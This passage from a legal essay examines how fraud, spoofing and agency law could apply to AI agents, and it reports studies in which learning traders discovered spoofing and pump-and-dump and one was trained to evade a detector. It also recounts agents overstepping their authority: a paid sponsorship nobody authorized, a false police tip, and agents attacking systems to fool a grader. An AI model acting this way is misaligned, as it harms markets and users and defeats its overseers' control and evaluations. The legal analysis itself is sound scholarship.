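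Charging an AI agent's spoofing as fraud would not make it easier to convict anyone. The deception described in *Smith* is the gap between the intent an order implies and the trader's real intent. Prosecutors would still have to identify a person who had that hidden intent, and also prove that the person meant to defraud.

### The programmer who did not trade

Coscia commissioned his software and used it himself. It is much harder to convict someone who only wrote the software, as prosecutors found with Jitesh Thakkar. Thakkar's company developed a program for Navinder Sarao, a London trader whose spoofing allegedly contributed to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that Sarao pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. Prosecutors charged Thakkar in 2018 with conspiracy and with aiding and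 abetting Sarao's spoofing.

Nobody disputed that a spoofer, Sarao, had used the software. The charge of aiding and abetting depended on whether Thakkar knew that Sarao would use it to spoof. *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (Perkins Coie, 2019) recounts that the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy mid-trial because there was no evidence of an agreement between the two men. The jury could not agree on the remaining counts, with ten of twelve jurors reportedly favoring acquittal. The judge declared a mistrial on April 9, 2019, and about two weeks later the government decided not to retry the case.

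Park, by contrast, had heard his client ask for a decoy, and he testified against Coscia at trial. Without a conversation like that, a programmer can say that he built what the customer ordered and left the trading to the customer. In Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, attorneys at Thompson Hine still advised companies that provide technical services to traders to prepare a defense in case their customers misbehave. The developer of a general AI model would be even harder to convict than Thakkar, who at least wrote trading software for a trader he knew.

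### Choosing not to know

A programmer or a trading firm might try to avoid liability by asking no questions. The doctrine of willful blindness limits this strategy by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the doctrine's modern form in a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011).

SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a deep fryer. A subsidiary of Global-Tech bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where it carried no American patent markings, and copied everything except its appearance. The subsidiary then hired an attorney to check whether its product infringed anyone's patent, but did not tell him that the product was a copy. The attorney found no infringement, and American retailers began to sell the subsidiary's fryer.

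SEB had to prove that the subsidiary knew the sales would infringe a patent. The Court held that willful blindness was enough to meet this requirement, and that withholding information from the attorney was evidence of it. The Court rejected the lower court's looser test, which required only deliberate indifference to a known risk, because the justices thought it came too close to recklessness or negligence.

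If a trading firm's managers strongly suspect that their agent is spoofing and tell staff to stop keeping records of canceled orders, a court could treat them as knowing about the spoofing because they deliberately avoided confirming it. That reasoning would not apply to managers who never thought to examine the cancellations, even if they were careless or reckless.

Willful blindness can also substitute only for proof of knowledge, and the spoofing statute requires intent. A person can, at least in principle, know that an order will be canceled without intending the cancellation. The doctrine would help a prosecutor show that the managers knew what their agent was doing, but the jury would still have to infer that they wanted it to continue.

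### What the programmer had in mind

A Singapore case shows how much a court can decide by looking only at the programmer. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left its order book almost empty. B2C2, a firm that traded there through its own software, had set a fallback price for such situations: 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, or about 250 times the market rate. Quoine's system was automatically closing out the positions of customers who had traded with borrowed money, and it bought ether from B2C2 at that price on their behalf. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

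In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that trading contracts with B2C2 were void because the other side had obviously made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. Software had made the trades, and no person on either side was aware of them at the time, so the majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal asked what B2C2's programmer had known from when he wrote the program until the contracts were formed. He had chosen a fallback price as a precaution and had not known that anybody would trade at it by mistake, so Quoine lost. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have let Quoine cancel the trades because any reasonable trader who learned of those prices would have recognized a serious error.

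*Quoine* was a contract dispute and does not bind American courts, but its reasoning closely resembles that of *Coscia*. Both courts looked at what a person had decided in advance about how a program should respond. The majority in *Quoine* relied on B2C2's program being deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Its programmer had therefore decided in advance what it would do. The programmer of a learning system leaves much of the system's behavior to training, so examining what he had in mind may reveal only a wish to make money.

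### Traders that learn to spoof

Researchers have tested whether that wish is enough to produce spoofing. They used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and learns which earn the most.

Byrd built a simulated stock market with 1,010 other traders. Ten of them were fast automated traders that studied the order book to predict prices, which made them easy to mislead. Byrd's learning trader could buy at the market price, place a bid slightly below it, refresh or cancel its open orders, sell its stock or do nothing. Its reward was its trading profit minus a small fee for each message to the exchange, with no term for spoofing.

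To measure the result, Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and trained a detector to recognize its sequences of orders. The detector scored each trader from 0 to 1, with higher scores for behavior that looked more like spoofing.

| Trader in Byrd's simulation | Average daily profit | Average detector score |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten honest rules | $517 | 0.000 |
| Handwritten spoofing rules | $48,627 | 0.842 |
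| Learning trader that could not cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 |
| Learning trader with all actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Learning trader steered away from spoofing by the detector | $21,871 | 0.043 |

In only ten simulated market days, the learning trader that could use all actions learned to place bids it did not need, wait for the fast traders to push the price up, and sell. It also had rare but catastrophic losses, probably when another trader accepted one of its spoof orders.

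The experiment shows that a profit goal can lead to spoofing, but the simulation made this unusually easy. Byrd chose the size of the bids and included traders that were easy to fool, so the profits don't show what a real agent could earn. The detector measured only whether a sequence of orders looked like spoofing. This was a reasonable substitute for the legal definition in Byrd's market, but it leaves out intent, which the statute requires.

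*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, by Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, uses a mathematical model and real market data to study a market maker, a trader that offers both to buy and to sell and profits from the difference in price. The model penalizes the market maker for holding too much stock. None of the market maker's available actions is labeled as spoofing, but its ordinary orders can amount to spoofing when placed in a certain sequence.

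Spoofing is profitable in this model because traders react to a lopsided order book, as they did in Nasdaq data from April 2023. Market orders to buy Apple stock arrived about nine times as often when most of the waiting orders were bids as when most were offers. For every stock they tested, Cartea and colleagues found a level of risk tolerance at which the most profitable strategy included spoofing. The more risk the market maker would tolerate, the more often it spoofed. These results describe what a successful learner would eventually do under the model's assumptions, and are not evidence that any algorithm on Nasdaq has spoofed.

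They found that the market maker sometimes benefits when another trader accepts its spoof order, because it can then quickly resell or buy back the stock at a profit. This is a problem for the law, because a human trader who misled the market this way but was happy to see the order fill would have a good argument that he never intended to cancel it.

Other kinds of manipulation may emerge too. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a trading program over 500 rounds of 21 steps each. The program had to start and end each round with no stock. It learned to "pump and dump", buying for 20 steps to push the price up and then selling everything at once. This made money when prices were moderately volatile, but earned no statistically significant profit when they were highly volatile.

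The researchers had assumed a market in which many small purchases raise the price more than one large sale lowers it, which created an opportunity for manipulation. Still, the trader found that opportunity without being told how prices worked. The spoofing statute would not apply to this strategy, because the trader does not cancel any orders. Prosecutors would have to charge some other form of manipulation, which would usually also require them to prove intent.

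*The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a review of such studies, concludes that spoofing by trading agents "arises often." The learning traders it describes operated in simulations, so that conclusion is too strong for real markets. One of them disguised its spoofing as ordinary market making, but its designers had deliberately trained it to evade a detector. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (2025) goes beyond orders by giving a learning trader a language model that writes social media posts. The paper predicts that autonomous traders will soon be promoting stocks online for profit, whether or not anyone planned it.

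### Coscia's evidence without Coscia

Suppose a firm deployed a trading agent like Byrd's in a real market, with no aim except profit, and the agent began to spoof. A prosecutor would have counterparts to only some of the evidence in *Coscia*.

| Evidence against Coscia | Counterpart at the firm |
|---|---|
| He asked for a program that would act "like a decoy" | A request for a program that makes money |
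| The designer confirmed the purpose of the large orders | A designer who can truthfully deny any such purpose |
| Written rules canceled large orders before they could fill | A general ability to cancel, which honest traders also need |
| Large orders rarely filled and small ones often did | Probably a similar pattern |
| Large orders were open for unusually short periods | Possibly a similar pattern |
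| He could not explain why only the large orders had this protection | Managers who may not know that the pattern exists |

The trading figures will probably still be available as evidence. In *Coscia*, they were evidence of the defendant's intent because he had commissioned the software and it worked as he wished. At this firm, the same figures would show what the software did, but the prosecutor could not connect them to any person's intent. If the managers learned of the spoofing only when the CFTC called, they did not intend to cancel those orders when the agent placed them.

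Legal scholars noticed this problem before the experiments. Gregory Scopino warned in 2015 that market offenses written around human intent fit automated trading systems poorly. Yavar Bathaee, in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), argued that intent tests fail when even a system's creators cannot explain its decisions, because its conduct then reveals little about what they wanted. Bathaee would keep those tests for systems that people supervise and understand, and relax them for systems that are opaque and act alone. Gina-Gail Fletcher argued in *Deterring Algorithmic Manipulation* (2021) that the law cannot deter manipulation by algorithms that learn because it focuses on intent.

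Defenders of the existing approach can reasonably reply that a firm's state of mind can change after it launches an agent, and that the agent places new orders each day. Once a manager has seen that the agent keeps placing large orders and canceling them, and understands that its profits depend on this, leaving it switched on is a decision to place more such orders. A jury could infer that the manager intends the agent to place and cancel them. Coscia was convicted despite claiming that his program simply worked that way, and the same defense would be no stronger for a manager who had read reports of the agent's trading.

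Elimu Kajunju similarly argues that AI companies cannot keep claiming to be surprised after repeated intrusions. The argument is stronger here because the trading firm would know exactly what its agent does and how often.

The research could also help prosecutors. Cartea and colleagues designed their conditions so that anyone with order-book data can check whether a particular market and level of risk tolerance will lead an algorithm to spoof. A firm that ran this test, got a positive result and deployed the agent anyway would struggle to argue that the spoofing was accidental. A firm that expected a positive result and canceled the test to avoid seeing it would come close to the conduct in *Global-Tech*.

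FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, warned firms more generally in its oversight report for 2026 that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets. The warning makes it harder for a firm to say that nobody could have foreseen the problem, but it doesn't show that the firm knew the problem was happening.

The reply therefore works only once somebody at the firm knows about the spoofing, or strongly suspects it and deliberately avoids finding out. It does not cover the trading before that, which could be thousands of orders in a morning for a fast agent. Nor does it cover a firm that never examined its agent's cancellations and had no particular reason to be suspicious. Under the CFTC's own guidance, that firm has not committed spoofing. It may have been reckless, however, and the CFTC's separate rule against reckless deception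 might apply, as might market rules that require no intent.

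## Treating the agent as an employee whose acts bind its employer

Under respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), that firm could be guilty if a human trader had spoofed on his own initiative, even if its managers knew nothing about it. Some scholars would apply this rule, or something close to it, to AI agents. A court could then hold the deployer responsible for what its agent did without finding that any manager wanted or knew about it.

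### What makes an employer liable

The rule comes from civil law. The American Law Institute summarized it in 2006 in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which courts often follow although it does not bind them. As Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* shows, the rule takes one sentence: an employer is liable for torts "committed by employees while acting within the scope of their employment." In practice, a court works through several steps:

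1. The wrongdoer worked for the defendant and under its control.
2. The wrongdoer committed a wrong, with whatever state of mind that wrong requires.
3. The wrongdoer was acting within the scope of employment, which roughly means doing the kind of work the job involved.
4. In a criminal case, the wrongdoer also acted at least partly to benefit the employer.

If a delivery driver runs a red light on her round and hits a cyclist, her employer must pay. If she takes the van to the beach on her day off and hits someone there, the employer normally doesn't have to pay. How carefully the employer hired and trained her makes no difference in either case. An employer can be liable under this rule without being at fault, but only if the employee committed a wrong.

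### The sugar rebates

Early English writers thought that a corporation could not commit a crime. American courts had largely abandoned that view by 1909, when the U.S. Supreme Court brought respondeat superior into federal criminal law in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States*.

In 1904 the railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the year. Its traffic managers feared that a Detroit dealer would ship by water instead, so they agreed by letter to an effective rate of 18 cents. The railroad collected the full rate on each shipment and later refunded the difference. The Elkins Act of 1903 made such rebates a crime and treated the acts of a railroad's employees within the scope of their work as the railroad's own. A jury convicted both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager, Fred Pomeroy.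 The court fined Pomeroy $6,000 and the railroad $108,000.

The railroad objected that its board and stockholders had never authorized a crime, and that a fine would punish innocent stockholders. The Court rejected both objections. Companies already had to pay damages for what their employees did on the job, even against "express orders", and the justices thought a criminal penalty went "only a step farther". They saw no good reason not to attribute agents' "knowledge and purposes" to the company when the agents acted within their authority.

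The Court's main reason was practical. Punishing only individuals had not stopped the rebates, because the railroads kept the business that the rebates brought in. Corporations also handled nearly all interstate commerce, so immunity for them would have left the government with little control over it. The Elkins Act expressly required courts to attribute employees' acts to the railroad, but federal courts have since applied the same reasoning to crimes for which Congress set no such requirement.

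### The case for extending the rule to AI agents

The Court's practical argument applies well to AI agents. If a hospital can be convicted when a clerk inflates its bills but not when an AI agent does, it can reduce its criminal risk by replacing the clerk with the agent. The hospital chose the agent, gave it access to the files, keeps the money it brings in and can switch it off. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that the law lets people act through others but makes them bear the consequences of that choice. On this reasoning, whether the "other" is a person should not matter much.

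Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, proposes making deployers liable for wrongs their machines commit "in the course of deployment." An injured person would not have to show that the deployer was careless or that the technology was unusually dangerous. Huberman argues that the existing alternatives in tort law may fail. A negligence suit requires a foreseeable risk, and the mistakes of a machine that learns may not be foreseeable. Courts also impose strict liability on abnormally dangerous activities, such as using explosives, but an automated car may be safer than a human driver.

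The rule would also stop deployers from avoiding liability by pointing to instructions they gave the agent. The hospital told its billing agent not to break the law, which helps the finance director who wrote the instruction. It would not help the hospital under *New York Central*, because a company is responsible even for employees who disobey.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, thinks tort law needs no new theory because AI agents largely resemble traditional products. Inadequate training data, for example, could count as a manufacturing defect. This may well be enough for someone injured by an AI agent, but showing a product defect does not help a prosecutor who must prove intent to defraud.

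### Whether software can be an agent in law

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes a comment in the *Restatement* that a computer program "is not capable of acting as a principal or an agent." The comment describes programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them.

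In *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, DeMott, who led the drafting of the *Restatement*, explains that an agent must be able to hold rights and owe obligations, which a program cannot do. A program therefore belongs in the same category as typewriters, calculators and fax machines, even if it makes transactions that nobody reviews.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) add two objections. Software cannot consent to work for anyone, and it does not fear the lost pay, damages and other sanctions that agency law relies on to keep human agents in line. They would use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, for example by limiting what an AI agent can do through the interfaces that connect it to other software.

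These are good reasons to doubt that the existing definition covers AI agents, but they don't rule out the law treating such agents as employees in the future. The *Restatement* says only that programs are instruments "at present", and Kolt notes that it cites a single article for this position and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Some scholars think the case for applying agency law gets stronger as software becomes more autonomous. Huberman proposes a new category for autonomous machines, "pure legal agents without legal personhood," which could make their deployers liable without having rights or duties of their own. The corporation is also a legal invention, and courts found ways to attribute intent to it once corporations conducted so much business.

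### Two civil cases

Courts and tribunals can hold a company responsible for its software without settling these questions. Desai and Riedl recount a dispute that began in 2022, when a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that a discount was available. The airline refused to honor the discount and argued before a civil tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

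In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's wrong answer. The argument would have been weak even if an employee had given the answer, since employers are often liable for what their staff tell customers. The tribunal regarded the chatbot as part of the airline's website and did not need to treat it as an employee. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the information accurate. Moffatt did not have to prove that any person or AI meant to mislead customers.

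*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, looks more like a ruling that an AI system can be an agent. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, a rejected applicant, alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In a July 2024 order quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024), Judge Rita Lin pointed out that the federal discrimination statutes cover employers and "any agent of" an employer. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) reports that Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an "employment agency" but found it plausible that it was an agent, because its customers had delegated to it the task of rejecting or advancing candidates. O'Hagan Meyer's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that Lin cited, as an example, a rejection email that Mobley received at 1:55 in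 the morning.

The alleged agent is Workday itself. A company is a legal person and can plainly be an agent, so Lin did not have to decide whether software can be one. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that "agent" has its common-law meaning in the main discrimination statute, and a common-law agent works under the principal's control. But employers that buy screening software may have little control over how it selects applicants, which makes the agency theory harder to apply. Chang proposes a doctrine called "functional control inversion" to solve this problem and finds support for it in Lin's order.

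The case is ongoing. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the court has conditionally allowed the age claims to proceed as a collective action. In June 2026, Lin also let claims under California's employment discrimination law go forward (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, 2026).

*Mobley* does not solve the intent problem either. The claims that reached this stage concern the screening's unequal effects, and a plaintiff can win them without proving that anyone meant to discriminate. The Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity has the same limitation because the court attributed access but no state of mind.

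### The employee must have the intent first

In *New York Central*, the traffic managers knew the published rate and deliberately arranged to refund part of it. Because the managers had this knowledge and purpose, the Court could attribute both to the railroad.

If a court declared the hospital's billing agent an employee, that would not show that the agent knew the codes on its false invoices were false, in the sense the fraud statute requires, or that it meant to deceive anyone. Without that knowledge or intent, the invoices were mistakes, and neither the agent nor the hospital has committed fraud.

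The most serious objection to the employee theory is that courts would struggle to decide whether a machine had intent, and it applies even if they fully accept Huberman's new category. Huberman's theory also requires the machine to have committed a wrong. Huberman would meet this requirement by adopting an "intentional stance", which means explaining the machine's behavior as if it had beliefs and goals. That is a modest step for negligence, because tort law compares a person's outward conduct with an objective standard and does not examine character. A court can decide whether an automated car braked later than a careful driver would have, but deciding whether a billing agent intended to defraud the government is much harder.

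Respondeat superior can attribute a worker's intent to a company only if the worker had that intent. A court would therefore need a second theory to establish intent, and might infer it from the agent's goal-directed behavior or combine what the hospital's human employees separately knew.

### An AI agent on a "frolic"

If a court did find intent, the prosecutor would still have to show that the agent acted within the scope of its work. Courts have long held employers liable for what an employee does during a detour, a minor departure from the employee's duties, but not during a frolic, a substantial departure for the employee's own purposes.

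Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, adapts this distinction to civil claims about AI agents. Yao would have courts examine the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step:

1. Had a human set an overall goal?
2. Does a recorded chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
4. Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by being irreversible or having legal consequences?

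The second question matters most in deciding whether the agent was on a frolic. Yao discusses Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed that he would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Heyneman had not authorized this, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao does not consider the sponsorship a frolic, because it was a way of getting him into Davos. An agent is on a frolic only if it has replaced the user's goal with a new one.

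The hospital's billing agent can illustrate both results. Suppose that, besides inflating codes, it sends the police a false tip linking a patient to an unsolved murder, much like the one Claude Haiku 4.5 sent in Philadelphia.

| Yao's question | Inflated billing codes | False tip about a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Had a human set a goal? | Yes, to maximize receipts lawfully | Yes, the same one |
| Does a chain connect the goal to the act? | Yes, higher codes bring in more money | No |
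| Was the act within the agent's capabilities and permissions? | Assigning codes was, but the hospital had forbidden unlawful billing | No |
| Did it cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation? | Yes | Yes |
| Was it a frolic? | No | Yes |

The traditional rule leads to the same answers. The hospital would be responsible for the inflated billing codes, if a court could find the necessary intent, but not for the false tip to the police. A clerk whose job is to assign codes is still doing the hospital's work when inflating some of them, and the hospital gets the extra money. Sending false tips to the police is not part of a billing clerk's job and does not benefit the hospital.

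Yao's approach differs from the employment rule in who pays. A user who sets a goal and leaves the method to the agent resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and clients are generally not liable for a contractor's methods. Yao would often place liability instead on the developer or deployer that gave the agent so much freedom. Since the hospital is also the deployer, it could still be liable for the codes. If the agent was on a frolic, Yao would release the user and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. This could compensate the patient accused in the tip, but a defective design does not prove that the developer knowingly made a false report to the police, so that offense would still go unpunished.

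DeMott rejects the comparison with a frolic. If a program malfunctions, even in a way that nobody anticipated, the user's legal position is the same as with any other faulty instrument. This seems right, because a billing agent has no private interests to pursue and no money to pay damages, whereas an employee on a frolic is pursuing her own purposes and the victim can sue her personally. Comparing the agent to an employee could give the hospital a defense that it would not have if the law treated the agent as an instrument, like a fax machine.

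Agency law's emphasis on control creates a related danger. Kolt quotes a warning that operators could avoid liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate", because principals are less likely to be liable for agents they don't control. A recent California statute, AB 316, limits such defenses. Yao notes that under the statute, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself simply by saying that the system acted autonomously.

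The Hugging Face intrusion would be a difficult case under the traditional rule. OpenAI had told its agents to use only the specified weakness, but disobedience alone does not put an act outside the scope of employment. The agents were also still trying to do well on their assigned test, so the attack looks more like a terrible way of doing the job than a frolic. A prosecutor would have more trouble meeting the requirement of a benefit to the employer. OpenAI wanted to measure what its models could do, and fooling the grader, as the agents were trying to do, would have spoiled the measurement, so they were not obviously acting for OpenAI.

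### Why the rule stops at companies

In *New York Central*, the U.S. Supreme Court did not decide whether the law can make an individual guilty of an employee's crime, because no individual had complained of this. Pomeroy had been convicted for his own part in the rebates. The railroad's lawyers had argued that the Elkins Act would make anyone who personally owned a railroad guilty in this way, and claimed that even the trial judge had thought such a law would probably be invalid.

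Individuals are normally guilty only of crimes they commit, order or help with. So even if a court accepted that the billing agent was an employee and intended to defraud, it could convict only the hospital on that basis, not the finance director. A doctor who ran a practice in her own name and used the same software would probably avoid conviction too, but if she had incorporated the practice, the government could prosecute her company.

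## Treating what a company knows collectively as its state of mind

Respondeat superior only works if some employee had the guilty state of mind, and in a large company there may be none. Suppose a hospital nurse knows that a patient's appointment lasted ten minutes, and a billing clerk knows that the invoice charges for an hour. If they never speak, neither knows that the invoice is false, although together they have all the facts.

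Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court combines what a company's employees know and treats the total as the company's knowledge. Otherwise a company could avoid knowing almost anything by dividing its work among enough employees. The doctrine seems promising for AI agents, which often have information that no employee has read, but courts have accepted it only within narrow limits.

### The bank and its good customer

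The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), in which Judge Bownes of the First Circuit upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals. Banks had to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000 within 15 days. A bank committed a felony if it willfully failed to do so as part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

James McDonough was a regular customer at one of the bank's branches. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single bundle of more than $10,000 in cash. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. It argued that several small checks did not amount to one large transaction. Bownes disagreed, because the regulations defined a transaction by the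 physical transfer of cash, and each withdrawal involved only one transfer.

Several employees knew something relevant:

- The head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough withdrew his money and knew about the reporting duty. An auditor had discussed with them what to do when a customer made several transactions in one day.
- Simona Wong, a teller, knew that the withdrawals were reportable because Murphy had told her.
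- Jayne Brady, a project coordinator, had sent a memo to all branch managers and head tellers in May 1983, telling them to report multiple transactions that added up to more than $10,000 in a day.
- Bank employees speculated that McDonough was a bookie and suspected that he was arranging his withdrawals to avoid a report.

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any one employee had learned on the job. She added that its knowledge was also "the totality of what all of the employees know", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule.

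The bank objected that the instruction would mean convicting it for poor internal communications. Bownes thought the instruction "not only proper but necessary" because large corporations divide their knowledge into compartments.

Besides knowledge, the government had to prove that the bank acted willfully, with a specific intent to disobey the law. The judge told the jury it could find willfulness if an employee had willfully failed to file a report, or if the bank as an institution had been flagrantly indifferent to its duties.

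There was evidence for both. Wong testified that Murphy had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer." After the bank investigated, an internal memo concluded that whoever managed the branch must have known "that something strange was going on." Bownes reasoned that a jury could find flagrant indifference because the staff did not even ask whether the withdrawals were reportable.

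The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough, Murphy and Orlandella. The case is famous for this outcome, but it is a weaker precedent for combining employees' knowledge than it appears. If Wong's testimony was true, Murphy knew everything she needed to know, and the verdict does not show whether the jury combined anyone's knowledge. The bank also had a legal duty to act on the information it held, and it is easier to blame a company for failing to put its facts together when it is required to report them.

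### Why adding up knowledge does not produce intent

Separate intentions don't combine into a new intention the way separate facts can combine into new knowledge. If a nurse means to keep honest records and a clerk means to send a correct invoice, their combined intentions don't amount to an intent to defraud.

The D.C. Circuit (2009) considered this problem in *United States v. Philip Morris*, a civil racketeering suit against tobacco companies over decades of false statements about smoking. The government had to prove specific intent to defraud. The companies objected that the trial judge had compared their public statements with what their employees collectively knew, without finding that any particular person intended to deceive. The appeals court was "dubious" of collective intent. It reasoned that a corporation acts and forms intent only through its employees, so a court must look at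 the state of mind of the people who made, ordered or approved a statement.

The court did not have to reject the theory outright, because the evidence against individual executives was overwhelming. In a 1971 television interview, for example, Philip Morris's president denied that cigarettes endangered pregnant women or their infants, although the company's head of research had told him otherwise two years before. Where there was no such direct proof, the court allowed a jury to infer that a top executive was lying if he publicly denied that smoking was addictive after the company's research had shown it was and its internal memos had acknowledged this, even if the memos had not reached him personally.

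The companies' shared knowledge was thus evidence of what particular executives knew, but it did not remove the need for a guilty executive. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2010), Altria Group, Philip Morris's parent company, asked the Supreme Court whether a corporation can have a specific intent to defraud when no individual in it does. The Court declined to hear the case.

The inference of knowledge in *Philip Morris* would be much weaker against a hospital whose billing agent inflates codes, because the fact that a code is false may appear only in an agent log that no one has opened. The tobacco executives, by contrast, worked among scientists who all accepted that smoking caused disease.

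A year later, in *USA v. Science Applications Intl* (2010), the same court also limited when employees' knowledge can be combined. The contractor in that case advised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission on the release and recycling of radioactive materials. It had certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working with companies that had a stake in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, a civil law against knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the government. The trial judge told the jury to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information" and decide whether that pool gave a reasonably complete picture of the false claims. The jury found the contractor liable for nearly $2 million in damages, which the Act tripled.

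The D.C. Circuit threw out that part of the verdict. The instruction allowed a jury to find a knowing violation by combining pieces of innocent knowledge held by people who had never met, even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. That would punish a company for negligence. The Act already covered deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and Congress had written those words with large, compartmentalized companies in mind.

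The court distinguished *Bank of New England* partly on the ground that intent in that case had depended on specific employees. This is a narrow reading, because the jury could also have convicted the bank for flagrant indifference as an institution. The court's other reason, that the statute has its own test for companies that keep themselves ignorant, is persuasive because it leaves judges with less need to invent another.

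Peterson and Nolette expect the government to rely on civil suits when an AI agent overbills it. Under *Science Applications*, the government could not win such a suit by combining the contents of the agent's log with what the billing staff knew. It could still argue that a hospital with no way to check whether its agent's billing codes were true had recklessly disregarded the truth.

### The split over securities fraud

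Appeals courts have disagreed most openly about corporate intent in securities cases. Under section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, investors who sue a company over a misleading statement must show that it acted with scienter. In *Structural Scienter*, Erickson (2024) sorted the courts by whose state of mind they count as the company's.

| Appeals court | Whose state of mind counts | The court's reason |
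|---|---|---|
| Fifth | Officials who made, ordered or approved the statement or supplied information for it, and other senior officers in special circumstances | Under agency law, the intent must actually exist in someone responsible for the statement |
| Eleventh | Much the same people | It followed the Fifth Circuit |
| Fourth | At least one corporate agent, whom the complaint need not name | The law on pleading requires a strong inference of scienter, not a name |
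| Seventh | An official who knew the truth, possibly unnamed | Some statements are so dramatically false that a knowledgeable official must have approved them |
| Second | Usually someone involved in the statement, but the company collectively in "exceedingly rare" cases | A dramatic falsehood can show collective fraud, as opposed to mismanagement |
| Ninth | Possibly the company collectively, though the court has never applied this theory and questioned it in 2022 | A statement may be so important and so false that some officials must have known |
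| Sixth | People responsible for the statement, plus senior managers and directors who tolerated or recklessly disregarded it | A company should not be liable because a low-level employee abroad knew better, but may be liable without a guilty speaker |

The First, Third, Eighth and Tenth Circuits had not chosen a side when Erickson wrote.

The courts differ less in practice than the table suggests. Even the Second Circuit, one of the two most open to collective scienter, places what the law firm Cahill Gordon (2020) calls a "heavy burden" on plaintiffs who rely on the theory. In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, a suit over statements about surgical gowns, the plaintiff alleged that some employees knew of problems with the gowns. The court found this insufficient without a link between those employees and the companies' statements.

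The Seventh Circuit explained its approach with a hypothetical in which General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. A court would not need to identify who lied, because officials who knew the claim was false would have reviewed an announcement that large. But this reasoning assumes that people review what a company publishes. If an AI agent drafted the sales report and released it without review, a court could no longer infer from the false figure that any official knew the truth.

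Erickson proposes that courts also consider how a company is organized, because a structure that keeps information from the people who speak for the company both encourages fraud and protects those people from liability. A company that lets an AI agent publish its accounts without anyone reading them first has chosen such a structure.

### When an AI system holds part of the information

The jury instruction in *Bank of New England* defined the bank's knowledge as the sum of what its employees knew. Suppose the hospital's finance director knows that revenue has jumped, while the AI agent's log records that it replaced thousands of accurate billing codes with more expensive ones. Together these facts would reveal the fraud, but an AI agent is not an employee, so a court that followed the instruction literally would not count the log's contents as part of the hospital's knowledge.

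Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, has made the best-known case for including such information. Writing for Oxford Law Blogs (2019), he argued that the law does not address corporate misconduct when automated systems do the "thinking" behind it. In his example, a bank's trading algorithm trades on inside information. The bank may appear from outside to have acted knowingly, but it escapes liability because none of its employees knew. When a company uses an algorithm in an employee's role, Diamantis would treat it as having the same mental state as a company whose employees behaved the same way.

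In the full article, *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), Diamantis proposes that the law should sometimes treat companies as "knowing" what is on their servers and "intending" what their automated systems decide. The title refers to a theory by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind. Their example was a man with memory loss who writes down addresses and consults his notebook as other people consult their memories. A company relies on its databases at least as heavily as this man relies on his notebook.

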